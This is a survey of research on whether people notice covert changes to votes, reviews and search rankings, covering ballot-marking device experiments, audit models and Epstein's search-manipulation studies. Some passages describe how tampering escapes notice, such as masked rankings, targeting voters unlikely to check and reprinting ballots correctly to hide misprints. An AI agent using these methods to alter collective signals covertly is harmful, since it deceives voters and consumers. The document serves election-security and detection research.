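# Whether people notice when automated agents alter votes and rankings

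## Collective signals and what it means to notice a change

A collective signal is a number or ranking made from many people's choices. Examples include the score beside a post on a discussion site, the average star rating of a product, the order in which a search engine lists pages (which depends partly on what other people have linked to and clicked), and the vote count in an election. People rely on these signals because they cannot inspect everything themselves. A shopper choosing among hundreds of kettles uses the experience of earlier buyers, and a voter who has seen one ballot out of thousands accepts the official total.

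A covert change is an alteration to a collective signal that nobody discloses to the people who rely on the signal. It may be made by an automated agent, which is a program that acts through accounts or inside a system without a person deciding each act. Automated agents range from scripts of a few lines to capable AI agents. The operator is the body that runs the vote, platform or ranking and holds its records, and it can make covert changes too.

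Estimates of how many people use these signals vary, but all are high. *Fake and misleading reviews*, a March 2026 press release from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites a survey in which 89% of UK adults said they use reviews when researching a product or service. *Reviews* (2025), British government guidance for review sites, gives the figure only as "more than half". *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) reports that reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers in Canada.

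These people want a rating to be evidence that many others, deciding separately, came to a similar view. They can rarely check this from the display. Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, use the term "signal provenance" for the missing information, meaning who or what produced a visible trace of activity, by what process and at what scale. Five hundred likes are good evidence of popularity if 500 people each decided to click and very poor evidence if one person's program clicked 500 times, but the number on the screen is the same in both cases.

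### From one person's choice to the displayed result

When a member of Reddit, a discussion site, votes a post up or down, the site stores the vote against that member's account. To determine what to display, it combines the post's votes using an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns individual inputs into a total, a score or an order. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes Reddit's basic rule: the score is upvotes minus downvotes, and a reader who sorts by "top" sees the highest scores first.

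Software can intervene at three points along this path. It can alter the record of a person's choice, so that an upvote is stored as a downvote or a voting machine prints a candidate the voter did not select. It can alter the set of votes counted, by adding votes that no real participant cast or dropping genuine ones. Or it can alter the rule for combining votes, so that the same votes produce a different score or order.

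Election security researchers divide the path in much the same way. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) ask for evidence that votes are "cast as intended", "collected as cast" and "tallied as collected", and add a check of the list of people who voted, which guards against ballot-box stuffing. The cast-as-intended check concerns the person's own record. The collection check exposes missing ballots and the voter list exposes extra ones, so together they protect the set of votes. The tally check covers the aggregation rule only in a narrow sense, because an election's rule is public before anyone votes and observers need only confirm that officials applied it correctly.

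Commercial platforms seldom give users a known correct result to compare against. Amazon tells sellers that it calculates star ratings with "machine-learned models instead of a simple average", taking into account how recent a review is and whether Amazon can verify the purchase. A shopper who averages the visible stars by hand and gets a different figure therefore has no evidence of tampering. Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to posts, favours notes with support from raters on opposing political sides. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X has tightened the rating thresholds and, since late 2025, has run a second learned model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The paper also notes that nobody has formally characterised what this family of ranking rules guarantees. Without such a guarantee, it is hard to say what an incorrect ranking would look like.

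Some operators have changed displayed totals for defensible reasons. For years, Reddit's administrators altered the visible upvote and downvote counts to confuse spammers, a practice called "vote fuzzing", according to The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site’s new voting system*. Many users knew about the practice, but none could tell how much of a particular total was real.

Five investigations that the Competition and Markets Authority opened in March 2026 show how the distinction applies to ordinary businesses. The regulator is examining whether Dignity, a funeral company, asked staff to write positive reviews, which would add false entries to the set counted. It is also examining whether one-star reviews moderated by the review company Feefo went missing from the car marketplace Autotrader and from its star ratings, which would shrink the set. A third question is whether the delivery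 platform Just Eat's ratings system itself inflated some scores. The fifth case fits none of the three places, because Pasta Evangelists allegedly offered customers discounts for five-star reviews, and the software would have stored exactly what each customer typed. The regulator had reached no conclusion when it announced the cases, and they were still open on 14 October, when Cochrane (2026) gave an update in *Direct consumer enforcement*.

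A change can also grow after it is displayed, because the displayed result influences the people who choose next. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) models a rating site where "conformist" users are more likely to look at and rate items with higher displayed averages. In a randomized experiment reported in *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), artificial positive votes raised final ratings by 25% on average. This influence makes detection harder because the later votes come from real people with real accounts and will pass authenticity checks. Deleting the false votes will not restore the result that would have emerged without them.

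### Who is in a position to see a change

Only the individual participant knows what he or she meant to choose, so only that person can compare the stored record with the intention behind it. Beyond this, the participant sees very little. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, observe that typical voters "have no eyes on the process": they cast their votes, go home and hear the outcome. During the years when Reddit fuzzed vote counts, a user could not even confirm a vote by watching the total rise by one.

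The crowd, meaning all participants and onlookers together, sees the displayed signal and can compare notes. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) distinguishes between what a voter can verify about one ballot, what voters can verify by collaborating, and what any single observer can verify across a whole election. How much the crowd can find out depends on what the operator publishes. Benaloh and colleagues describe the simplest case of extensive publication, in which the authority posts every voter's name and vote on a public board. Each voter can check their own entry, and anyone can add up the votes. This method makes all votes public and depends on enough voters checking their entries, since no voter can check another's. A trending list has no comparable public record, so its readers see only the final ranking.

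Operators see far more than users do. Amazon's *Behind the scenes* lists some of the data its models use to judge a review: ties to other accounts, sign-in activity, the reviewer's history and reports of abuse from customers. Amazon says it stopped more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, and that over 99% of the products customers view have only authentic reviews. That percentage may be too high, because a fake that Amazon's systems missed would count as authentic. The Competition and Markets Authority quotes an estimate that up to 50% of online reviews are fake. The two figures cover different populations, and shoppers cannot test either.

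An operator's view is also limited. If malicious software on a voter's device switches the selection before sending it, the operator receives a vote that looks normal. If the operator made the change itself, its ability to see the change doesn't protect anyone else.

The outside auditor is a researcher, journalist or regulator who does not run the system and must rely on public information or what the law compels firms to disclose. In Britain, a firm can be fined up to 1% of its global turnover if it conceals evidence or, without a legitimate reason, withholds information the regulator has requested. Researchers usually depend on public data. Long and Huang had unusually good data because they studied Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency token and a public ledger records the transactions. They found that the busiest 0.1% of creator accounts had launched 26.6% of all tokens.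 The site's summary card for a token shows buyers its name, price information and creator, but not how many other tokens that creator has launched. Even with the full ledger, Long and Huang could identify only accounts, not the people or programs behind them.

### How researchers measure noticing

An observer's detection rate is the share of altered cases they notice, and their false alarm rate is the share of unaltered cases they report as altered. The detection rate means little by itself, since a person who calls every result rigged will achieve 100%.

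The false alarm rate matters most when tampering is rare. Suppose 10 polls out of 1,000 contain false votes, and an observer detects 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. The observer will correctly flag 8 polls and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990, so roughly six in seven flagged polls will be false alarms.

Many experiments cannot measure a false alarm rate. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues altered one race on every ballot in a mock polling place, so there were no unaltered ballots on which to raise a false alarm. They measured noticing at several points. An observer recorded whether each participant looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds, an exit survey asked whether anything about the ballot had seemed odd, and the researchers logged who complained to a poll worker. Because the survey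 question is a hint, only a complaint made before it clearly shows unprompted noticing, which means noticing an alteration without having been told to look for one.

Results with and without a prompt can differ greatly. In that mock polling place, 6.6% of the participants who received no special instructions told a poll worker that something was wrong. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required people to compare their ballots with the list of choices they had voted from, and counted only four errors across 1,440 contests. These results are compatible because whether voters can find a change is a separate matter from whether they check, a distinction reflected in the title of *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020). Kortum and colleagues also report accuracy over all contests, including those they had not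 altered, which is different from a detection rate.

People who notice a changed vote may not report it, and reporting it may not protect them. They may blame a slip of their own finger, or complain but have no evidence. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) describes a voter who touches candidate A on a screen and receives a printed ballot marked for B. Because the ballot is secret, nobody else saw the touch, and the voter cannot prove what happened. An election official who receives such complaints has no good response. If officials voided an election once complaints passed some threshold, a small group of dishonest voters could void any election they disliked. If officials investigated instead, they would have little to go on except the same unprovable complaints.

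Appel and colleagues set two requirements for voting systems. A system is contestable if a software fault that changes the outcome can always produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct, which lets them answer false alarms. This evidence protects the public only if somebody acts on it. The public can also be protected without noticing anything, as when an operator removes false reviews before customers see them.

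### A poll of 1,000 votes

A covert change can look ordinary. Suppose an online poll stands at 500 votes for each of two options, and an automated agent adds 30 votes to one side. That side now has 530 of 1,030 votes, so its share has risen from 50% to about 51.5%.

Whether that looks odd depends on how much a share would vary by chance. For *n* independent votes from a public in which a proportion *p* favours one option, the standard error, a measure of the typical chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,000, this is about 1.6 percentage points. The agent moved the share by about 1.5 points. If the public were evenly divided, the share would differ from one half by at least that much, in either direction, in more than a third of polls of this size with no tampering. But the agent's votes also changed the result from a tie to a win by 30 votes.

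The agent would have to add about 64 votes to cross the usual threshold for statistical surprise, which is about two standard errors. An observer who raised the alarm at that threshold would wrongly flag about one in twenty honest, evenly divided polls. The test also assumes that the observer knows the true split is even, which someone who sees only the displayed result does not know. This problem remains in larger polls. If an agent adds 3,000 votes to a poll of 100,000, the share again moves to 51.5%, now more than nine standard errors from an even split, but a reader with no reason to expect an even split will conclude that one option is slightly more popular.

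*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in an automatic detector for ratings. A limited sample of honest ratings always differs somewhat from what is expected, so the method subtracts the gap that chance alone would produce and treats the remainder as evidence. It still needs a reference distribution for comparison, and it allows for error in that reference too.

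The observer of the poll needs a reference record, meaning independent evidence of what the signal should have been. If a sign-in list has 1,000 names and the poll records 1,030 votes, the observer can tell without any statistics that votes were added. But the record must cover what the agent altered. If the agent instead switches 15 stored votes from one side to the other, the result is 515 to 485, again a share of 51.5% and a lead of 30, but the total still matches the sign-in list. Only the 15 people whose votes were switched could recognise the change, and each could vouch for only one vote.

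## When a machine changes a person's own vote

A voter holding a printed copy of her own vote is better placed to notice a covert change than almost anyone else who relies on votes or rankings. She knows what the printout should say and can object before it is counted. Millions of American voters use ballot-marking devices, which give them such a printout. Researchers have altered these printouts in mock elections to find out how many people notice.

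### What the device does

A ballot-marking device is a touch-screen computer connected to a printer. The voter selects candidates, looks over a summary page called the review screen, and presses a button to print. The printed sheet is the official ballot, and on most systems the voter carries it to a scanner, which reads it and drops it into a box. In 2021 The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that about 21% of US voters lived in places that used the devices and 70% in places that relied on hand-marked ballots.

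Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, gives the case for buying these machines. They offer large text, audio and several languages, stop people from choosing too many candidates in a contest, and let one voting centre serve districts with thousands of different ballots.

Wallach also distinguishes two ways malicious software could misprint a ballot. Some devices print a barcode for the scanner beside the text for the voter, and the software could encode a different vote in the barcode. Voters could not see this, but anyone who later compared the barcode with the text would find it, and a single mismatched ballot would prove that something had gone wrong. Alternatively, the whole printout could name a candidate the voter did not choose. A hand recount would then count the wrong vote, because the printout would be consistent. Only the voter can catch this second change,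 by checking the printout before scanning it.

### The Ann Arbor experiment

Bernhard and colleagues set up their mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019. They bought used voting machines on eBay, modified them to print ballots, and loaded 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot so participants would recognise some of the names. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new type of voting machine. The review screen always showed their true choices, but the software altered one randomly chosen contest on every printout, usually by switching the vote to another candidate, deleting the vote, or filling in a contest the voter had left blank.

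Ninety-one participants voted without any special instruction. About 40% of them looked at the printout for two seconds or more, and 7.8% correctly identified the change in the exit survey. The 6.6% who told a poll worker were six people. Six other groups received some kind of help, with these results:

| Help given | People | Looked at printout | Identified change in survey | Told a poll worker |
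|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 39.7% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| At the scanner: "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| At the scanner: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 38.7% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Written slate, plus the "official record" statement | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
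| Written slate, plus the "carefully reviewed" question | 21 | 95.2% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

The sign did not significantly increase reporting, and 11 of the 30 people in that group did not notice the sign. A reminder at check-in, before people had voted, did no better. Reporting was higher when the poll worker spoke after the ballot was printed, but only the combination in the last row produced a statistically significant increase.

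That 86% is 18 of 21 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 65% to 95%. The poll worker said a different sentence to the other slate group, and only 5 of its 13 members reported the change. Bernhard and colleagues warn that they have too little data to determine the size of these effects, and that small differences in wording seem to matter.

Participants could keep a slate, a list of candidates to vote for, with them throughout. It served as a reference record, so they could compare two pieces of paper instead of relying on memory. The experimenters generated the slate at random, so it did not express participants' own preferences, and some people ignored it. In the survey, 73% of the 26 people who followed the slate exactly identified the change, compared with one of the eight who departed from it. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters bring their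 own list to the polls, though they did not test personal lists.

Party labels seem to have given some people a similar point of comparison. Among participants who voted for one party throughout, 15 out of 105 caught the change, and six of them wrote that they had noticed a candidate from the wrong party. People may also catch changes more often in prominent contests. When the software changed a vote in one of the first five contests, which included those for governor and US senator, 14% of participants without help identified the change, about twice the overall rate.

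### Being able to check and actually checking

Low detection rates like these combine the two failures described earlier, not checking and checking but missing the change. A Rice University group measured them separately in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, with 108 participants who all had a slate. Of the half who received written and spoken reminders to check the printout, 44% examined it, compared with 2% of the half who received none. Participants also examined the printout more often when the ballot was short (33% with five contests, 14% with 40).

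In all, 25 people (23.1% of participants) looked, and 19 of them (76%) found at least one altered vote, so 17.6% of all participants noticed. The 76% may be too high for voters in general, because people who choose to check are probably more careful than people who don't.

Kortum and colleagues then instructed 64 people, before voting and again after the ballot had printed, to look for differences between the printout and their vote. Over 1,440 contests, participants missed three alterations and reported one that hadn't happened, an accuracy of 99.8%.

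Most of those contests were unaltered. If the researchers divided participants evenly among their conditions, they altered about 224 of the 1,440 contests, and someone who flagged nothing would have been 84% accurate. Participants did much better than that, detecting about 98.7% of the altered contests and wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of the unaltered ones.

Kortum and colleagues conclude that no perceptual or cognitive limit prevents people from noticing changed votes, and that officials should concentrate on getting voters to check. The Ann Arbor results support this only in part. When the poll worker told participants that the paper was the official record, 23 of 25 looked at it, but only four reported the change. Among participants who had no help, 36 looked and six reported it. In both groups, about five out of six people who looked did not report the change. When participants had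 a slate and were asked about reviewing each selection, 20 looked and 18 reported the change.

Looking at a printout for two seconds is therefore poor evidence that a voter has checked it. Every participant in the Houston experiments had a list to compare with the printout, and Kortum and colleagues acknowledge that the list almost certainly helped. Their result and the 6.6% from Ann Arbor come from different tasks. People compare two lists almost perfectly when they are required to and have time, but they do badly when they glance at a printout and rely on memory. Persuading voters to look may achieve little unless they also have something to compare the ballot with.

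People can fail to remember even a choice made moments earlier well enough to notice that the outcome differs from it, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. In experiments that the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall began publishing in 2005, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. The group later altered people's answers to a political questionnaire during a Swedish election campaign, and people missed most of those changes too. A vote for a well-known candidate is probably easier to remember than a preference between strangers' faces, but a vote for a county office near the bottom of a long ballot may not be.

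The earlier voting studies that Bernhard and colleagues cite also found that most participants missed errors. Only 12–40% detected errors on the review screens of electronic voting machines, even in studies that told people whom to vote for. In a laboratory study of machines that printed a paper record beside the screen, 17% detected a mismatch, although other researchers have criticised that study's methods. Wallach reports a higher detection rate for the Rice review-screen experiments, between a third and a half, depending on the set-up.

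### Behaviour in real elections

Researchers cannot alter real ballots to test whether people take more care when their vote counts, but they can time how long voters look at their ballots. Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks observed 87 voters during a primary in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in May 2018. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, a blog post by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, reports that 47% did not look at the printed ballot, which had 18 contests. The rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds.

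A much larger study took place in Georgia on Election Day 2020, after the state began requiring ballot-marking devices for all in-person voters. Observers timed more than 4,000 voters in 39 precincts. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which obtained the study through a records request, 20% did not check their ballots, 31% looked for less than a second, 30% for one to five seconds and 19% for more than five seconds.

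The timings do not support a claim as strong as that of Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, who said the study showed that voters do review their ballots for accuracy. People in the Houston experiment, who checked almost perfectly, took an average of 57 seconds for five contests and 226 seconds for 40, or about 11 and six seconds per contest. At that pace, a Georgia voter who looked for five seconds would not have finished checking one contest. A glance could still reveal a wrong name at the top of the ballot, and Georgia had no reports of incorrectly printed ballots that year.

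DeMillo, Kadel and Marks also tested voters' memory near Chattanooga in August 2018. They stopped people leaving a polling place, showed them an unmarked ballot and asked whether it was the one they had just voted on. Some people saw the correct ballot, and others saw one with the wrong set of candidates for one office. Of those who saw a wrong ballot, 44% said something was wrong, as did 14% of those who saw the correct one.

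This second test is weak evidence about altered votes because it asked people to recognise a list of candidates rather than their own choices. A critical reader objected on the Princeton blog that one of the substituted contests had only one candidate and another was at the bottom of the ballot, so many voters had little reason to remember either. The reader also objected that nobody had recorded the delay between voting and the test, or how long people studied the ballot. Wallach dismisses both Tennessee studies as uncontrolled, but this matters less for the Gatlinburg observation, which recorded only whether people looked and for how long. The Georgia study's results are broadly similar.

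### Why voters do not check

Chapman, Baumeister and Quesenbery watched 35 people vote and interviewed them afterwards for *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each person voted once by hand and once on one of three ballot-marking devices, and the devices printed what people had selected.

Many participants did not know what the printout was for. Fewer than half understood that they cast their vote at the scanner. Others thought that the machine, or "the cloud", had already recorded their vote and that the paper was a backup or a receipt. One Los Angeles voter thought the paper was a copy to keep, as did some people in Ann Arbor. When a poll worker in Ann Arbor asked one participant about reviewing the printout, the participant replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

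The instructions on the devices encouraged this mistake by telling people to check the review screen carefully and then describing printing with words such as "final" or "last chance". But a voter who finds an error on the paper can usually hand it back and start again, which officials call spoiling a ballot. Other participants said they had never considered that a printer might print something different from what was on the screen, because their printers at home did not.

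The voters in this study checked their work on the screen. Of the 16 people who made a confirmed mistake on a device, five corrected it while voting, six corrected it from the review screen, and none corrected it from the printout. *How voters review and verify ballots*, a summary by the Center for Civic Design, which did the research, gives average times of 59 seconds on the review screen and 32 seconds for checking and casting the paper combined.

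This is a sensible way to catch one's own mistakes, but it does not protect against software that shows the correct vote on the screen and prints a different one. More formal education does not seem to solve the problem either. The participants in Baltimore had the least formal education of the three groups but were the most likely to check the printout, and two-thirds of them made some attempt to verify it.

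More recent work looks at what might change voters' habits. *Legibility of Summary-Style Printed Ballots* (Baumeister, Quesenbery and Laskowski, 2025) examines what makes a printout easy to verify. *Check it to Protect it* (2025) used mock elections with 60 Rice undergraduates to study what leads people to verify at all. Kortum and colleagues suggest a separate checking station between the device and the ballot box, where voters could take their time without holding up the queue.

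### How many complaints an attack would cause

The public can learn of an attack even if only some voters notice it. If software altered thousands of ballots, even a low detection rate would produce some complaints. Chapman and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how many voters would have to notice, and Bernhard and colleagues offer a simple model for working it out.

Suppose *n* people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by a fraction *m* of all votes. Each switched vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the rival, which closes the gap by two. To erase the lead, *nm*/2 altered ballots must therefore reach the ballot box. If voters detect and correct a fraction *d* of alterations, only 1 − *d* of them survive, so the software has to alter at least *nm*/(2(1 − *d*)) ballots. A fraction *d* of those voters complain. As a share of everyone who voted, the complaints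 come to at least:

*m* × *d* / (2(1 − *d*))

In an election with 100,000 voters and a margin of 0.5%, 250 altered ballots must go uncorrected to erase the margin. At the Ann Arbor detection rate of 6.6%, the software would need to alter about 268 ballots, and about 18 people, or 0.018% of voters, would complain. At the 86% rate of the most successful group, it would need to alter nearly 1,800 ballots, and more than 1,500 people, or about 1.5% of voters, would complain.

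Complaints rise faster than the detection rate because each corrected ballot both adds a complaint and forces the software to alter another ballot. Improving a low detection rate adds few complaints. Doubling it from 7% to 14% would bring the total in this example to only about 40. If officials took serious action once 1% of voters complained, voters would have to detect 80% of alterations to trigger it. A threshold of 0.1%, which might be enough to prompt an investigation, would require them to detect 29%.

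Two of the model's assumptions favour the defence. One is that software picks its targets at random, when it might be able to pick people who seem unlikely to check. The other is that everyone who notices a wrong vote reports it, but in Ann Arbor, five of the 44 survey respondents who mentioned a discrepancy thought they might have made the mistake themselves.

### Telling a true complaint from a mistaken one

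Eighteen complaints would matter if officials could trust each of them, but a voter cannot prove what she touched on the screen, as the previous section explained. Honest mistakes also make complaints harder to trust. In the study by Chapman and colleagues, 16 of 35 people made an error on a device that was working properly, and five of them cast a ballot that did not reflect what they wanted. If one of those five had noticed the wrong name on the paper, she could have sincerely told a poll worker that the machine had changed her vote.

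Wallach expects most people who find a wrong vote to return to the poll workers' table, "perhaps sheepishly admit to having made a mistake", and ask for a fresh ballot rather than accuse the machine. The records would then show, at most, another spoiled ballot. Appel adds that malicious software could print the second ballot correctly, making the first error look like the voter's own.

When Wallach wrote, nobody had good figures for how often voters normally spoil ballots on these devices. He assumed a rate of 1%, taken from the statistician Philip Stark, a critic of the devices. In the election of 100,000 voters, that would mean about 1,000 spoiled ballots without tampering, and chance would typically move the number by about 30. An extra 18 spoiled ballots would therefore go unnoticed, but an extra 1,500 would be obvious.

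### Wallach's case for keeping the devices

Wallach accepts that a device can misprint votes but argues that election officials can manage the risk. He first asks them to count spoiled ballots while voting is under way. With 200,000 ballots and a normal spoilage rate of 1%, 74 extra spoiled ballots would be a statistical warning. If voters noticed one alteration in ten, software could shift the margin by only about 0.74 percentage points without triggering that warning. In a county with 1.2 million ballots, the limit would be 0.3 points.

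He regarded one in ten as pessimistic, given the review-screen experiments. The Ann Arbor study then found 6.6% among voters without help. At that rate, software could move the margin in the election with 200,000 ballots by just over one point, enough to reverse many close results, before the count of spoiled ballots gave a warning. Counting spoiled ballots is cheap and worth doing, but it would protect a close election only if voters checked far better than they did in Ann Arbor.

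Wallach's second proposal depends much less on voters. During the election, trained auditors would follow a script to vote on randomly chosen devices, compare the printout with the script, and keep those ballots out of the ballot box. If a device alters a fraction *p* of ballots, the chance that *n* audits catch at least one alteration is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% of ballots altered, 500 audits would succeed more than 99% of the time. The number of audits needed does not grow with the number of voters, so the method is relatively cheap for a large county.

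The script also lets an auditor prove that a machine misprinted a vote, because he has a written record of what to enter and observers can watch him enter it. One confirmed misprint would justify taking devices out of service and starting a criminal investigation. But officials could not recover the votes already altered, since nobody could know what those voters had intended. Wallach therefore wants states to have emergency laws that let them rerun an election after a cyberattack, as they might after a hurricane.

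Stark objects that software might alter ballots only for some voters, such as those who vote slowly or use large text, so an auditor who moves quickly through a script would never trigger it. Wallach responds that auditors can use records from past elections to write scripts that imitate the choices and pace of real voters. He calls this a tractable engineering problem, but auditors could still miss the tampering if the scripts don't imitate voters closely enough.

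Wallach concedes that random audits are also weak at catching tampering in small contests. Voters in Baytown, Texas, cast about 9,000 votes on local propositions, in a county where 1.2 million people voted. If software altered 400 of those ballots, 300 audits spread at random across the county would have only about a 10% chance of catching it. He suggests sending extra auditors to places with heated local contests or unusual numbers of spoiled ballots.

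Appel and colleagues, whose earlier paper Wallach was answering, reject the devices for general use because most voters do not review the printout and many who do miss the error. Bernhard and colleagues also prefer hand-marked ballots until someone shows that voters verify printouts effectively in real elections. But hand-marked ballots also contain mistakes. In the Chapman study, ten of the 11 people who made a confirmed mistake with a pen left it uncorrected, compared with five of the 16 who made one on a device. Some people with disabilities also cannot mark a paper ballot unaided.

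Some states reserve the devices for voters who ask for them. In Maryland, according to Bernhard and colleagues, 1.8% of voters used one. In an election with 100,000 voters, that would be 1,800 people, and software trying to overturn a 0.5% margin would have to alter about 268 of their ballots, or 15%. At the Ann Arbor detection rate, 18 people would complain. Officials would normally expect 18 spoiled ballots from this group, at a spoilage rate of 1%, so the complaints would double the total. Twenty live audits would have a 96% chance of catching the fault. However, the checking then falls to a group that includes many voters with impaired vision, who may find a printed ballot especially hard to read.

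## When the order of a list is changed

Readers of search results can't check the order the way a voter can check the name on her ballot, because they never saw the honest ranking and can't work it out. If a page appears third, they can't tell whether an honest ranking would have put it first or fortieth. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson point out in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* that people outside the search companies know little about how the algorithms filter and rank pages.

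Unlike a ballot misprinted by software, which has something false on it, a reordered list can consist entirely of genuine items. Software can move a page from third place to thirtieth without changing the page itself, so a reader could open every link and find no error.

People are less able to detect a changed ranking than a changed vote total by comparing what they see, because search engines and social media sites adjust rankings to each user. A difference between two people's lists may simply reflect personalisation. Users also cannot easily go back to an earlier list. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, argue that search results leave no paper trail for authorities to follow, because the engine generates them on the spot and they then disappear.

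### The same 30 results in different orders

Most of the experimental evidence on whether people notice a biased ranking comes from the psychologist Robert Epstein and his collaborators. He and Ronald Robertson published their first five experiments in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to a US Senate committee.

The American experiments used a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which returned 30 real search results about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Independent raters had judged how strongly each linked page favoured either candidate. One group of participants saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last, and another group saw the reverse. A control group saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone could open all 30 pages, so only the order differed.

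Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated each candidate and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use the search engine before answering the same questions again. The researchers chose a foreign election so that the American participants would have no settled preference.

To measure the effect, Epstein and Robertson defined "vote manipulation power". Take everyone who saw a biased list, and let *x* be the number who supported the candidate favoured by their own list before searching. If *x*′ is the number who supported that candidate afterwards, then:

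vote manipulation power = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

The largest of the American experiments had 2,100 participants, and 1,400 of them saw biased lists. Before searching, 701 of these supported the candidate their list favoured. Afterwards 961 did, an increase of 37.1%.

The 37% figure is a relative increase: the favoured candidate's share of the group rose from 50.1% to 68.6%. Everyone in the group was undecided and had just seen biased results. If such people made up a tenth of an electorate, the same shift would move the candidate's overall share by just under two points, which could still decide a close election.

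The control group helps separate the effect of the order from the effect of the pages. Gillard gained 44 supporters among the 700 people who saw the balanced list, perhaps because her pages were more persuasive. Compared with that group, the pro-Gillard list added 128 supporters and the pro-Abbott list took away 132, so the order had almost the same effect in both directions.

Biased rankings had less effect on people who knew the candidates. In the same experiment, vote manipulation power was 38.7% among participants who were unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% among the few who knew them well. Epstein and Robertson also tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, using rankings that favoured one of three prominent politicians. These voters knew all three well, and vote manipulation power was 10.6%.

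### How many people noticed

After the second vote, the researchers asked participants whether anything about the search rankings had "bothered" them, and invited them to explain. They avoided the word "bias" because a leading question can produce false reports. They counted participants as aware only if they said yes and gave an explanation that suggested awareness of bias.

By this measure, 120 of the 1,400 Americans (8.6%) who saw biased lists in the large experiment were aware of the bias. In India, 10 out of 2,150 people were.

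The researchers disguised the bias in the American lists by swapping the third result with the 28th, so that a page supporting the other candidate appeared near the top. They call this a mask. In each of three smaller experiments in San Diego, 68 people saw biased lists. With no mask, 25% of them noticed the bias. When the fourth result was swapped with the 27th, 15% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the swap was at third place, nobody did, though zero out of 68 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

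*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals in Britain's 2015 election. This time there was no mask, so all 15 pages for one candidate came before the 15 pages for the other. The vote manipulation power was 39.0%, close to the earlier result, and only 8.1% of participants showed awareness of the bias.

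In other experiments without a mask, people noticed bias much more often. Epstein and Li tested opinions about artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation, and between 28.6% and 50.3% of the people who saw biased lists noticed the bias. They describe their 38.2% for artificial intelligence as consistent with earlier unmasked experiments, but it is nearly five times the 8.1% from 2017. Participants knew most about the arguments over sexual orientation but noticed bias least often on that subject, so familiarity doesn't explain the spread.

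Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, moved the test to an imitation of YouTube with 40 videos about the 2019 Australian election. A third of the people who saw a biased order noticed it. In a further experiment, they put two opposing videos in second and third place, and the share who noticed fell to 14.6%.

| What participants searched or watched | Participants | Mask | Noticed bias | Shift towards favoured side |
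|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, San Diego | 102 | None | 25% | 48.4% |
| Australian election, San Diego | 102 | Fourth result swapped | 15% | 63.3% |
| Australian election, San Diego | 102 | Third result swapped | 0% | 36.7% |
| Australian election, US online sample | 2,100 | Third result swapped | 8.6% | 37.1% |
| British election, online sample | 1,200 | None | 8.1% | 39.0% |
| Artificial intelligence | 378 | None | 38.2% | 25.0% |
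| Fracking | 394 | None | 50.3% | 30.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 365 | None | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Australian election videos | 959 | None | 33.0% | 51.5% |
| Australian election videos | 491 | Second and third videos swapped | 14.6% | 65.6% |

Even these crude masks lowered awareness without removing the shift. The shift was larger in the masked video experiment, but the researchers ran the two video experiments separately and did not randomly assign people between them, so the difference does not prove that a mask makes a biased order more persuasive.

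*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (Epstein, Newland and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest recent figure. Participants used imitations of Google, X and Amazon's Alexa one after another, all favouring the same candidate, and 5.5% showed awareness of the bias. Only the Google imitation relied on reordering. The X imitation inserted a negative news alert about the other candidate into an otherwise neutral feed, and the Alexa imitation gave a one-sided spoken answer.

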